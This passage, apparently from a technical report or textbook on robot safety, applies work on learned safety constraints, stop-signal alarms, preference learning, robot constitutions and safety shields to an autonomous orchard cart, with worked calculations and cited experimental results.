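People hidden by leaves are even harder to detect. Jain and Kothari (2026) found in *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* that a lidar on the ground saw too little through vegetation to detect objects reliably. Merging ordinary and thermal images made people stand out better in scenes with little contrast. Their detector reached a mean average precision of about 0.83 on the three main classes of a public set of thermal images. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed objects with false alarms. The score does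 not measure how often the detector would miss a picker behind a branch, because it averages over several kinds of object and was not measured on people hidden by leaves.

The manufacturer will therefore have to measure the cart's own miss rate in the orchard where it will work. People of different sizes should stand, crouch, lie down and climb ladders at 2, 3, 4.4 and 6.75 m, in the open and behind leaves, at noon and in low sun, in dry weather and in rain. A test should count as a miss if the cart doesn't detect the person in time to stop, since a detector that finds people in nine images out of ten may still miss the same crouching picker in every image until the cart is too close to stop. If the cart reliably finds people only up to 3 m on a rainy evening, it should drive at no more than 0.56 m/s until the weather clears, even when the row looks empty.

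## Learning safety constraints from people

The distances and speeds above follow from measurements, such as how hard the cart brakes and how fast people walk. Some limits are harder to put into a formula. The cart should not drive over a picker's bag, which can look like a sack, a jacket or a heap of leaves, and it should not bend a branch so that it whips back into somebody's face. A driver with a week's experience in the orchard follows both rules but would struggle to state either in metres and seconds. Engineers can try to learn such limits from how people drive, when they stop the robot, which of two runs they prefer, or rules they write in ordinary language.

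### Inferring a limit from safe driving

Inverse constraint learning starts from recorded drives that respect a limit, and from a reward function for the task, such as one point for each metre of progress. It looks for tempting behaviour that the drivers avoided. If the quickest way down the row leads over a bag and every driver steers round it, there is probably a rule against driving over bags. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe the procedure as a loop:

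1. Begin with a constraint that permits everything.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can within the current constraint, using constrained training of the kind described earlier. The first such policy drives straight over the bag.
3. Train a classifier to tell the states that the policies reached from the states that the drivers reached. Its score becomes the new constraint, with a high cost wherever only the policies went.
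4. Return to step 2, until the policy no longer goes where the drivers would not.

In symbols, step 3 picks the constraint *c* that maximises J(π, c) − J(πᴱ, c), averaged over the tasks and the policies trained so far. J(π, c) is the total cost of a policy's drives under *c*, and J(πᴱ, c) is the total cost of the drivers' own drives. The loop produces a neural network that classifies any state as permitted or forbidden.

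The method depends heavily on the reward function, because it can treat any preference the reward leaves out as a safety constraint. Suppose the drivers avoid a muddy strip to save an hour of cleaning. If the reward doesn't include a penalty for mud, the learned constraint will forbid the strip as strictly as it forbids the bag.

### The unavoidable-failure set

Qadri and colleagues proved that the loop recovers the set of all states from which no action can prevent failure. This set is called the backward reachable tube, though "unavoidable-failure set" describes it better. It is larger than what one would expect the loop to recover, which is the patch of ground under the bag that the drivers were avoiding. They call that smaller set the failure set, the states in which failure has already happened.

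The cart shows the difference. Suppose a bag lies *x* metres ahead in a row too narrow to steer round it. The failure set is x ≤ 0. A cart that brakes at once from speed *v* with deceleration *a* still travels v²/2a, so the unavoidable-failure set is

x < v²/2a

At 1.5 m/s, the cart cannot stop before hitting the bag if it is closer than 0.75 m on dry ground or 1.5 m on wet grass. From one metre away, it can still stop in time on dry ground, but on wet grass it can no longer avoid hitting it.

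The proof relies on the fact that a driver who never hits the bag also never enters a state from which hitting it is certain. The best drive is therefore the same whether the rule forbids only the collision or also the states that make it inevitable, so no amount of safe driving can reveal which rule the driver had in mind. The theorem assumes perfect training and drivers who together visit every safe state. Real drivers visit only a small part of these states, so a learned constraint may also forbid safe states that no driver visited.

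Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle. They used about 200 demonstrations for an agile car and for a sluggish one with less than half the range of speed and steering commands. Trained policies, not people, produced all the demonstrations. The learned constraints resembled the unavoidable-failure sets that a numerical solver computed from the equations of motion. The sluggish car's set was larger, and the agile car's was almost the same as the obstacle itself. Earlier research had mostly used agile systems, which helps explain why people mistook the learned constraint for the failure set.

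A learned constraint therefore reflects the braking available during the demonstrations. If the farmer records the drives on dry ground and then uses the constraint on wet grass, it still lets the cart continue at 1.5 m/s when the bag is one metre away. Even if the cart brakes at that moment, it hits the bag at 0.87 m/s. A robot with worn brakes or a heavier load would have the same problem. Conversely, a constraint learned on wet grass makes the cart stop 0.75 m sooner than it needs to on dry ground, which wastes time but hurts nobody.

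Qadri and colleagues conclude that transfer tends to make a robot too cautious. This is more reassuring than the wet-grass example because they assume that the designer trains a new policy with the new robot's own dynamics, so that it learns to stay out of the forbidden region altogether. On wet grass, such a policy would correctly start braking 1.5 m from the bag. A cart that only compares its present state with the constraint does not plan ahead in this way. The safety specification should therefore record the brakes, load and ground used in the demonstrations, and require new demonstrations or a new calculation before the constraint is used on a robot that needs more distance to stop.

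They also suggest a remedy they have not tested, which is to collect demonstrations on robots with different dynamics and forbid only the states that every learned constraint forbids. The result would be closer to the failure set, from which engineers could compute the right margin for any robot's brakes.

### Learning without breaking anything

During training, the policy in this loop drives over many bags. This is harmless in a simulator, but few farmers have one that models bending branches accurately. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn a model of the robot's motion from the safe drives alone. They then alter the driver's commands slightly and use the model to predict the resulting drive. If the predicted drive would have earned more reward than the real one, the method labels it unsafe,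 because the driver presumably had a reason not to take it.

This inference is sound if the driver's route really is the best one permitted, because any better route must then break a rule. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The best competing method scored 0.43, even though it also had data from runs that might have broken the limits. But robots that planned their routes with the learned maps still spent 4% to 9% of the time in forbidden areas, compared with 0% to 6% for a planner with the true map. Those rates may be tolerable when the forbidden areas protect people's bags, but not when they protect people's feet.

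The method also relies on a known reward function and on a motion model that stays accurate some distance from the recorded drives. It can only find limits that keep the driver from a higher reward. If a drain lies hidden in the grass beside the track and driving there would save no time, no imagined drive over the drain earns a higher reward than the recorded ones, so the method doesn't find it.

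### Limits that a farmer can read

*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for limits in two simple forms, a distance between two things and a tilt, instead of using a neural network to score states, which a farmer cannot inspect. The software picks out points on the objects in a video with depth information, tracks them, and searches for the numbers that best explain the demonstrator's movements.

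The search uses a fact about optimal paths. If *J* is the effort of a path and g ≤ 0 is a limit on it, then at the best permitted path

∇J + λ∇g = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg = 0

Minimising effort pulls the path inwards, and the limit pushes it outwards with strength λ, which is zero wherever the path does not touch the limit. A detour that effort alone cannot explain therefore shows that a limit is acting there, and the path's closest approach gives the size of that limit. The full method adds terms for the robot's motion and the bounds on its controls.

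In all 1,000 simulated runs with a small wheeled robot, the planned path kept the learned clearance. Another method kept it in 18% of runs, and two others in 0%. The learned clearance was off by 1.1 cm in simulation and 2.1 cm on a real robot. The real robot then completed five test runs without a violation. A robot arm also learned to carry a cup past an obstacle without tilting the cup more than 30°.

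Tracking errors produce errors of similar size in the learned limit. When the team added random errors of 1 cm to the tracked points, the learned clearance was off by 1.5 cm, and with 10 cm errors it was off by 12 cm. A camera following the tip of a twig through leaves could easily be that inaccurate, so the specification needs a margin on top of the learned figure. The method also finds only the kinds of limit that someone has listed for it. Whether a branch whips back depends on how far the cart has bent it, which is neither a distance to a face nor a tilt. A designer would have to think of that quantity before the demonstrations could supply the number.

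### Asking for the most useful demonstration

Most drives down a row give little information about bags, because most of the row is empty. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner choose which demonstrations to request. They represent the unknown limit with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point, with greater uncertainty farther from the data. The method finds the point on the estimated edge of the forbidden region where the model is least certain, then requests a drive between a start and a goal on either side of that point. The positions are chosen so that the shortest permitted route touches the edge and reveals where the edge is.

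On the hardest of three simulated tasks with a wheeled robot, this method misjudged 11 of 2,500 test points, compared with 127 when the starts and goals were random. With a simulated quadcopter, 99.2% of its judgements were right, compared with 94.2% for random starts and goals.

The "demonstrator" was a program that always took the smoothest, shortest route allowed. In an orchard, a person might give the bag an extra half metre out of politeness, which would shift the learned edge by the same amount. The method is also designed to request drives close to danger. Its settings allowed end points that the model rated as only 55% likely to be safe, and for some start points 30%. On a farm, these drives should be done with an old bag and a dummy's head in place of a picker.

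### Learning from stop signals

Watching a robot and pressing a button is easier than driving it well. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches recorded or simulated runs and presses a button to end any run at the moment it starts to look unsafe. The method uses the states in which the person pressed the button, along with the runs they let finish, to build an alarm with a guaranteed limit on how often it misses a moment when the person would have pressed.

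The guarantee comes from conformal calibration, which sets an alarm threshold from past data. Suppose there are *N* recorded stops and the alarm may miss at most a fraction ε of future ones. For each stop *i*, let αᵢ be the distance to the nearest other stop, by any measure of how different two states are. Then compute

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ and r = the k-th smallest αᵢ

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The alarm sounds whenever the robot's state is within *r* of any recorded stop.

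It works because, if a new stop arises in the same way as the N old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank when all N + 1 are ranked by how isolated they are. The chance that it ranks among the first *k* is therefore k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.

Suppose a picker watching the cart pass bags stops it nine times, at gaps between wheel and bag of 5, 8, 12, 14, 19, 25, 27, 34 and 50 cm. The distances from each of these gaps to the nearest other one are 3, 3, 2, 2, 5, 2, 2, 7 and 16 cm. If the alarm may miss one stop in five, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest distance is 7 cm. The cart then raises the alarm at any gap within 7 cm of a recorded one, which means gaps up to 41 cm and from 43 to 57 cm.

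The guarantee allows the absurd silent strip at 42 cm because it limits only the share of missed stops, not where they fall. If the alarm may miss only one stop in ten, *r* rises to 16 cm, and the alarm covers everything up to 66 cm. A limit of one in twenty is impossible with nine stops, since it takes at least nineteen. The guarantee holds on average over many sets of nine stops, so an alarm based on one particular set can do noticeably worse.

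A more refined score subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

### Tests of the stop-signal alarm

Feldman and colleagues first tested the alarm on a simulated quadcopter that had no information about the four obstacles in its room and crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 recorded crashes and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the alarm interrupted the dangerous flights among 50 new ones, and none of the 50 crashed.

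An alarm that only halts the robot leaves its task unfinished, so the quadcopter also had a backup plan. When its planned path entered the suspect region, it steered towards the nearest flight that had ended safely. This cut the collision rate from 52% to 14%. Simply forbidding the suspect region resulted in a rate of 32%, because the quadcopter changed its routes and crashed near the corners of obstacles, where few crashes had been recorded. Similarly, if the cart learns to avoid every place where pickers stopped it, it could start making mistakes in other places.

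Another test used camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit with every method of summarising the images. A simple statistical summary fitted to this task raised fewer false alarms than a large pretrained image model.

For the hardware test, a researcher stopped 52 of 100 simulated flights when the quadcopter came too close to a table, a ladder or a gate. In 30 real flights, the corrected quadcopter flew higher over the table and no longer went through the ladder. The alarm score still crossed its threshold occasionally, perhaps because the real quadcopter did not fly exactly like the simulated one.

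The rooms did not change, and nobody walked through them. The judgements also came from one person at a time, and people differ in how much danger they accept. Feldman and colleagues suggest checking whether an alarm built from one person's decisions to stop the robot also covers another person's. If it doesn't, the robot can sound the alarm whenever either person would have stopped it. This is a sensible default for an orchard, because the most nervous picker has the same right to feel safe as anyone else.

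### Preferences that mix safety with the task

People can also compare two recorded runs and say which they prefer. The standard model gives each run a score *u* and assumes that people choose run A over run B with probability

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

If A scores 2 and the alternative scores 0, for example, people choose A 88% of the time. Training finds a reward function whose scores best predict the recorded choices.

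A person's choice between two runs does not show the reason for it. A picker may prefer a run because the cart kept clear of her bag, or because it came slowly and gave her time to finish a branch. The farmer, who wants fruit at the packing shed by noon, dislikes slow carts but agrees that they should keep clear of the bag. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study groups like this, whose members want different things but share a sense of what is unsafe.

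A single learned reward provably ranks safe runs above unsafe ones if everyone's dislike of danger outweighs any disagreement about the task and the data is unlimited. But the reward also reflects the preferences of whoever supplied the most comparisons. Suppose ten pickers and one farmer compare a cart's runs, and an engineer adds the learned reward to a new one for finishing rows. If the learned reward has a large weight, the cart moves slowly, as the pickers prefer, but if the weight is small, it finishes on time and drives over bags.

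Lin and Brown address this by learning a range of skills instead of one reward. A network sorts the comparisons by the kind of person who seems to have made them, and the software trains one driving skill for each kind. A second policy then switches between these skills to do the new task. Every skill respects the shared limits, so the combination should too, but this follows only if each skill is also safe when it starts from the states in which the others leave the cart.

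The table gives averages over six simulated tasks. A task reward of 1 equals the reward of a method that was given the true safety rule, and a violation score of 1 equals the score from training for the task alone.

| Method | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from mixed preferences, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
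| Skills learned from mixed preferences, two versions | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from preferences about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The last row suggests that an easier solution for the cart is to ask the pickers separately which run was safer and which was more useful. There would then be much less need to separate safety from usefulness in their answers afterwards.

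A computer generated all the preferences from the true rewards, so nobody knows how well the method works with real pickers, who may sometimes prefer a quick, close pass to a long wait. When Lin and Brown reversed some of the labels at random, safety got worse but the task reward hardly changed, so a farmer who watched only the number of crates delivered would not notice the drop in safety.

### Written rules for robots

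The most direct way to tell a robot about bags and branches is in words. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a designer adds to the start of every request to a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text. The model then checks whether an instruction breaks the rules.

Writing a list of safety rules from scratch can leave gaps, so Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues generate the rules from images in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They start with an ordinary photograph taken by a robot or a person in a home or office. A model proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. The first model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene and a rule against the bad ones. One of these rules is to "never point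 a running chainsaw at any living being".

This produces thousands of rules, many of them nearly identical. A merging step keeps a rule only if the list does not already cover it and it does not conflict with the rest. An amending step then prompts a language model for a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to handle that case, and repeats. For instance, a ban on harming humans would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm.

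The team tested the results on its benchmark, ASIMOV, which contains questions about the altered photographs, situations based on injury reports from American emergency departments, and moral dilemmas. The score is the share of questions on which the model's verdict agrees with people's. Amending one generated constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution scored 84.3%, higher than the model scored with no constitution or with one written by people.

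With a score of 84.3%, the model still disagrees with people on about one question in six, and the score counts a needless refusal the same as a dangerous approval. The benchmark also tests only how the model judges instructions, not how the robot moves. "Take the crates to the end of the row" is harmless as an instruction, so the model would approve it even if the route leads over a bag. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate, protected module that would check every instruction before it reaches the robot's body, but they did not build it, and they say their constitutions are not meant for uses that need safety guarantees.

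Rules from homes and offices can also work badly outdoors. One of the generated constitutions tells the robot not to damage plants and to avoid contact with obstacles. A cart that followed this literally would never enter a crop row. The advantage over the other methods is that the farmer can read the rule, see the problem and change it.

An engineer can go further and translate a rule into a check that a computer evaluates many times a second. In the logic introduced at the start, the rule about branches might become

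□ (cart touching a branch ∧ face within 3 m of the branch ⇒ speed ≤ 0.3 m/s)

where ∧ means "and" and the figures are illustrative. A language model may answer the same question differently on different days, whereas this check always gives the same result for the same inputs. Like the earlier rule about people within 3 m, it is only as good as its detectors, here one for contact with branches and another for faces among leaves. Somebody who knows the orchard should read the translation, because 0.3 m/s may still be too fast for a stiff branch.

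### Dangers that nobody showed the robot

A child might crawl under the parked cart to hide, but no driver in the recordings set off with a child underneath, no picker pressed the button because of one, and nobody compared two runs in which this happened.

Inverse constraint learning forbids places that the trained policy visits and the drivers do not. If the simulator contains no children under carts, the policy never visits that state either, and the network's score for it is unreliable. The stop-signal alarm goes off only if the situation resembles an earlier stop. Feldman and colleagues measured this effect by recording crashes only from flights that began in one half of a room. As more of the test flights began in the second half, the miss rate rose far above its 5% target. When a quarter of the recorded flights had started in that second half, the miss rate stayed near 5%. A few examples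 of each kind of danger can therefore greatly reduce missed dangers, but someone has to know which kinds exist in order to collect them.

A designer could reverse the default and raise the alarm whenever the robot is far from every state known to be safe. Feldman and colleagues tried this too, but it produced many false alarms because ordinary flights often began in unfamiliar places. An orchard changes every week, so this rule would make the cart stop constantly.

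Written rules work best for hazards this farm has never seen, because a language model's training text includes accounts of them, such as children hiding under vehicles. The robot still needs a sensor that can detect a child under the cart to apply the rule. The farmer and the pickers can list accidents and near misses from other farms, and the manufacturer can stage these with dummies or in simulation. People can then demonstrate, stop and compare runs that would be too dangerous to try for real.

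### Which limits to write by hand

Learned limits cannot ensure that a robot meets the strictest requirements, because calibrating them would take too much data. The specification allows one strike on a person in five million rows. Suppose a watcher would stop the cart in one row out of twenty, and every stop that the alarm missed led to a strike. The alarm could then miss at most one stop in 250,000, and conformal calibration would need about as many recorded stops. At ten a day, collecting them would take 100 working years. If only one missed stop in a hundred led to a strike, 2,500 stops would be enough, but collecting them would still take a year, and the orchard would have to stay the same throughout. At such a low miss rate, the alarm's radius would also equal the distance between the most isolated stop and its nearest neighbour, so the alarm might sound almost constantly.

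The manufacturer should therefore write by hand every limit that protects people from serious injury and can be derived from physics or law. These limits include the separation distances, the steepest permitted slope, and the rules that the cart must stand still within 1.3 m of a person and must be restarted deliberately after anyone has reached under it. The manufacturer should also write the order of priority between people, animals and property by hand, because it is a decision rather than a pattern to be learned from somebody's driving.

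Learning from people suits limits that are less critical than these, such as how much room to leave around a bag or which twigs the cart may push aside. A branch that could hit someone's face falls in between, since even a twig can blind an eye. For that case, a hand-written speed limit should apply wherever the cart is near people and foliage. Demonstrations may lower that limit for stiff branches but never raise it.

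Some learned limits are permissions, for example that a certain kind of greenery is safe to drive through. A wrong permission is more dangerous than a wrong prohibition, so a learned permission should not replace the second sensor's check on what is behind the leaves. After delivery, the farmer's new stop signals may make the cart more careful immediately, but the manufacturer should repeat the risk assessment before the cart uses any of them to relax a limit.

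## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A limit in the specification protects people only if the cart applies it to every command that the learned policy sends to the wheels. The shield enforces the limits in this way, and engineers then have to verify the shield and its failsafe manoeuvre, which are far simpler than the policy.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Control engineers worked this way long before robots learned from data. In the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, a sophisticated controller runs the machine, and a simple, thoroughly tested one takes over before the sophisticated one can cause an accident. Errors in the sophisticated controller don't make the machine unsafe, because safety depends only on the simple controller and the switch between the two. On the orchard cart, the policy is the sophisticated controller, and the simple one could be a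 few lines of code that apply the brakes.

The switch has to act early, because braking at the last moment is too late. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sets out a precise rule that builds on earlier research. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can bring the machine to a safe resting state without a failure on the way, and then keep it there. The switch accepts an action if the next state is recoverable, and otherwise hands over to the simple controller.

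Under this rule, a machine that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one, whatever the policy proposes. Every accepted action leads to a recoverable state by definition. After a refusal, the simple controller moves the machine one step along a path that ends safely. The rest of that path also ends safely, so the new state is recoverable too.

The argument assumes that the current state and the action fully determine the next state, which is untrue when people are walking around. Shields differ mainly in how they work out which states are recoverable and how they account for moving people.

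### Checking each step against a prepared stop

SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues built for robot arms, prepares a complete stop before it allows the next movement. It repeats the following cycle about 167 times a second:

1. Compute the short movement that the policy's action would produce.
2. Add a full braking manoeuvre along the same path, ending at a standstill.
3. Compute all the space that each part of the person's body could occupy until the robot has stopped, given the last measured position, the measurement error and delay, and a top speed of 1.6 m/s. Compute the space that the robot could occupy in the same way, with an allowance for imprecise movement.
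4. If the person and the robot could not be in the same place at the same time, carry out the movement. Otherwise discard the new plan and carry out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed.

The proof of safety is by induction. The robot starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. In every later cycle, it either follows a new plan that passed the check or continues an old one, and both plans bring it to a standstill before anyone can reach it.

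Suppose the cart ran this check ten times a second, with a picker 4.9 m away on dry ground. At full speed, the cart needs 4.4 m to react and stop. Another tenth of a second at that speed could bring the two 0.31 m closer, leaving 4.59 m, so the step passes. If the picker does walk towards the cart, the next check starts from 4.59 m, and one more step could leave only 4.28 m, so that step fails. The cart then begins the stop that the previous check approved, for which 4.59 m is enough.

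Thumm and colleagues also let the arm touch people, within the energy limits described earlier. Because a clamped hand tolerates so little energy, the shield checks whether each possible contact could clamp the person. It rules clamping out if the gap between the arm and the nearest wall or table is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from that surface. It treats two hands that might lie on top of each other as one thicker body part.

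To measure the benefit of these refinements, the team recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws beside a stationary arm, then replayed the recordings next to a simulated arm with a blunt tool. The table shows how much of the planned movement the simulated arm completed, compared with an arm without a shield.

| Rule | Movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m | 6.8% |
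| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Allow no contact, but brake only at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| Allow gentle contact, always assuming clamping | 82.3% |
| Allow gentle contact, checking whether clamping is possible | 92.6% |

Tests on a real arm in an indoor laboratory gave similar results, with 93.7% for the full method and 55.9% for the version that allows no contact. The team also drove the arm into a measuring device set up to imitate different body parts, and no impact exceeded its force limit.

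A 400 kg cart cannot use the last two rows because its contact with people would seldom be gentle enough. It could still gain a lot from the rule in the third row. A fixed zone stops the robot whenever anyone is near, whereas the cycle accounts for the robot's current speed and direction.

The proof relies on conditions that are easier to meet in a laboratory than in an orchard. The shield needs the person's position to within a fixed error and delay, which motion-tracking cameras provided in the experiments. The proof also assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, though a child can run at 4 m/s. The robot must follow its planned path to within a known error, which is hard to guarantee for wheels on wet grass. The contact rules also need a map of everything the robot could trap somebody against, which in an orchard includes every trunk and post. If leaves hide a picker completely,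 step 3 computes no space for that picker, and the plan passes.

### Changing an action as little as possible

SARA shield either carries out the proposed movement or brakes. A control barrier function lets a shield correct an action gradually. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, use this approach for a wheeled robot. An engineer chooses a function h(x) that is positive when state *x* is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The shield permits an action *u* only if

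ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, *h* is zero and may not fall at all, so the robot cannot cross it. For many robots ḣ is a linear function of *u*, and the shield can find the closest permitted action by solving a small quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

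If the policy's action already satisfies the inequality, the answer is that same action.

For the cart approaching a picker, let *h* be the distance to spare at the moment the brakes take hold. This is the gap the cart will have by then, minus the gap it needs to stop from speed *v* while the picker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. If the cart keeps a constant speed until then, *h* equals the measured distance minus the protective separation distance. With *u* as the cart's acceleration and *a* as its full braking deceleration,

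ḣ = −(v + 1.6)(1 + u/a)

because the gap closes at v + 1.6 metres per second, and speeding up also lengthens the gap the cart needs. Putting this into the inequality gives

u ≤ a(αh/(v + 1.6) − 1)

The quadratic program is easy to solve because it has only one variable. The shield passes on the policy's acceleration if it is below this bound, and otherwise uses the bound. The table assumes that the policy proposes a constant 1.5 m/s, that α is 1 per second, and that the cart is still moving at full speed in each row.

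| Distance to the picker | Dry ground | Wet grass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | No change | No change |
| 8 m | No change | Brake at 0.45 m/s² |
| 7 m | Brake at 0.24 m/s² | Brake at 0.69 m/s² |
| 6 m | Brake at 0.73 m/s² | No solution |
| 5 m | Brake at 1.21 m/s² | No solution |
| 4.4 m | Brake at 1.5 m/s² | No solution |

A larger α delays the correction and makes it sharper. With α at 2 per second, the cart on dry ground would keep its speed until the picker was about 6 m away. At the edge, the inequality always requires full braking, so a shield that used the dry value of *a* on wet grass would brake too late.

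"No solution" means that even full braking cannot satisfy the inequality. This happens if a picker steps out from behind a tree 5 m ahead on wet grass. It can also happen near several people or obstacles, because each adds an inequality and these may conflict. The specification has to state what the cart does in such cases, and full braking is the sensible choice. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a shield that instead carries out the policy's original action when the program has no solution. This may be acceptable in an experiment with bottles and boxes, but a specification for work near people should forbid it.

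The inequality for the cart involves only braking. If the shield is also allowed to steer, the smallest correction might be a swerve, so the program needs an inequality for each ladder and person beside the cart as well as the picker in front.

### Learning the danger from camera images

A barrier function needs an equation for the danger, and there is no good one for a branch that whips back into someone's face. Latent safety filters learn such dangers from images. They rely on a world model made of two neural networks. One compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state *z*, and the other predicts the next latent state for any action.

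Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, add a classifier ℓ(z), trained on images labelled safe or failed, which is negative when a failure is visible. They then define a value function

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions *a* of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state. *V* is the lowest score that the robot cannot avoid, even if it takes the best action at every step. If the scores along the best possible course are 0.8, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.9, *V* is −0.2, because a later recovery does not undo the failure. The states with negative *V* form the unavoidable-failure set, as far as the world model can represent it. The shield lets an action through if it leads to a state with *V* above a small margin, and otherwise carries out the action with the highest *V*.

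A latent state may contain hundreds of numbers, so nobody can compute *V* exactly. Reinforcement learning approximates it by trying actions inside the world model, which avoids further failures on the real robot. The recordings used to train the world model must still include some failures.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. When a person controlled the arm remotely, the filter corrected only the movements that would have spilled the sweets. They also report that a filter reduced failures by 63.6% for a policy trained by imitation.

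*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that a user can show the robot a picture of what to avoid. The filter compares the current latent state with that of the picture, and a calibrated threshold limits how similar the two may become. A farmer could photograph a new type of irrigation valve without another round of training. The calibration covers only the similarity measure, not the value function built on it, so the method is better suited to protecting valves than people.

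### Unfamiliar states that look safe

Even a perfect value function would cover only what the world model learned from its data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car. There were two forbidden areas, and the car never entered one of them in the training data. When they used the model to predict a drive into that area, it predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. A filter based on this prediction would let the car drive in. Similarly, if no recording shows a child crawling under the cart, the world model may predict that the child disappears.

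Their remedy is to treat unfamiliarity as a failure. Several small networks, each trained from a different starting point, predict the next latent state. In familiar situations they have learned to agree, and in unfamiliar ones their predictions spread out. The disagreement *u* is the uncertainty of the combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The subtraction removes ordinary randomness, such as a branch swaying in the wind, about which all the networks are equally unsure. A new score then replaces ℓ:

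min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is the largest disagreement allowed. Because the value function looks ahead, the robot turns away before it reaches a state that the model cannot predict.

Conformal calibration sets ε. In one test with the simulated car, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 made the filter reject more safe states.

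In a harder simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Without a filter, it failed in 41% of attempts and succeeded in 58%. With the original latent filter, it failed in 30% and succeeded in 68%, and with the filter that accounts for uncertainty, it failed in 20% and succeeded in 72%. A cruder measure of uncertainty, which did not subtract the ordinary randomness, reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded sequences that had knocked over a Jenga tower on a real arm in a laboratory, and the filter that accounts for uncertainty prevented more of the collapses than the original one.

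The calibration uses only recordings of familiar situations, so it limits how often the filter mistakes something familiar for something new, but not how often it misses a new danger. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or appears in the images. That assumption rarely holds in an orchard with wind and low sun.

### Tests near moving people

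The control barrier function needs the person's position and speed, which the robot often has to estimate from images. Yoo and colleagues trained a neural network to skip this estimation step. They built a realistic simulation of each test site from video. In the simulation, a "teacher" shield used exact positions to solve the quadratic program, and a "student" network learned to produce the same corrected action from three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the policy's proposal. The teacher ignored anyone outside the camera's view in all three images, because the student could not have learned to react to them.

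They tested the student with three navigation policies at one outdoor and two indoor sites. Each run included a moving person, and five people who were not in the training data took turns in the real-robot tests. The table combines results from the three policies and shows figures without the shield before each arrow and with it after.

| Setting | Runs with and without, each | Hit a person | Hit something else | Ran out of time | Reached the goal |
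|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, outdoors | 300 | 17% → 6% | 29% → 3% | 2% → 9% | 52% → 82% |
| Simulation, indoors | 600 | 24% → 13% | 24% → 3% | 5% → 14% | 47% → 70% |
| Real robot, outdoors | 30 | 27% → 3% | 30% → 17% | 3% → 13% | 40% → 67% |
| Real robot, indoors | 60 | 35% → 15% | 22% → 7% | 2% → 8% | 42% → 70% |

The shield reduced collisions in every setting. Because a collision ended the run, the shielded robot also reached its goal more often. The closest evidence for a cart is the outdoor test on the real robot, which hit a person once in 30 runs with the shield and eight times without it. Indoors, the shielded robot still hit somebody in nine of 60 runs, and both rates are too high for a machine used on a farm.

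Even a student that imitated the teacher perfectly would sometimes hit people in simulation. The teacher hit a person in 7.3% of simulated runs, probably in part because it ignored people outside the camera's view. Including a margin for sudden changes in walking speed lowered the student's rate of hitting people in simulation from 15.3% to 10.8%. More cameras might lower it further. Each student learned only one site, and Yoo and colleagues leave unseen sites to future work.

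Combining sensors may also help. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) trained latent filters for a walking robot, which had fewer collisions when its filter used both camera and lidar than when it used only one. The obstacle was a blue bin, though, which is much easier to recognise than a crouching picker.

### Shields for vision-language-action policies

A shield is especially useful for a vision-language-action policy, because the policy may receive instructions in places its training didn't cover. Two recent shields protect objects around a robot arm controlled by π0.5, one such policy, without retraining the policy.

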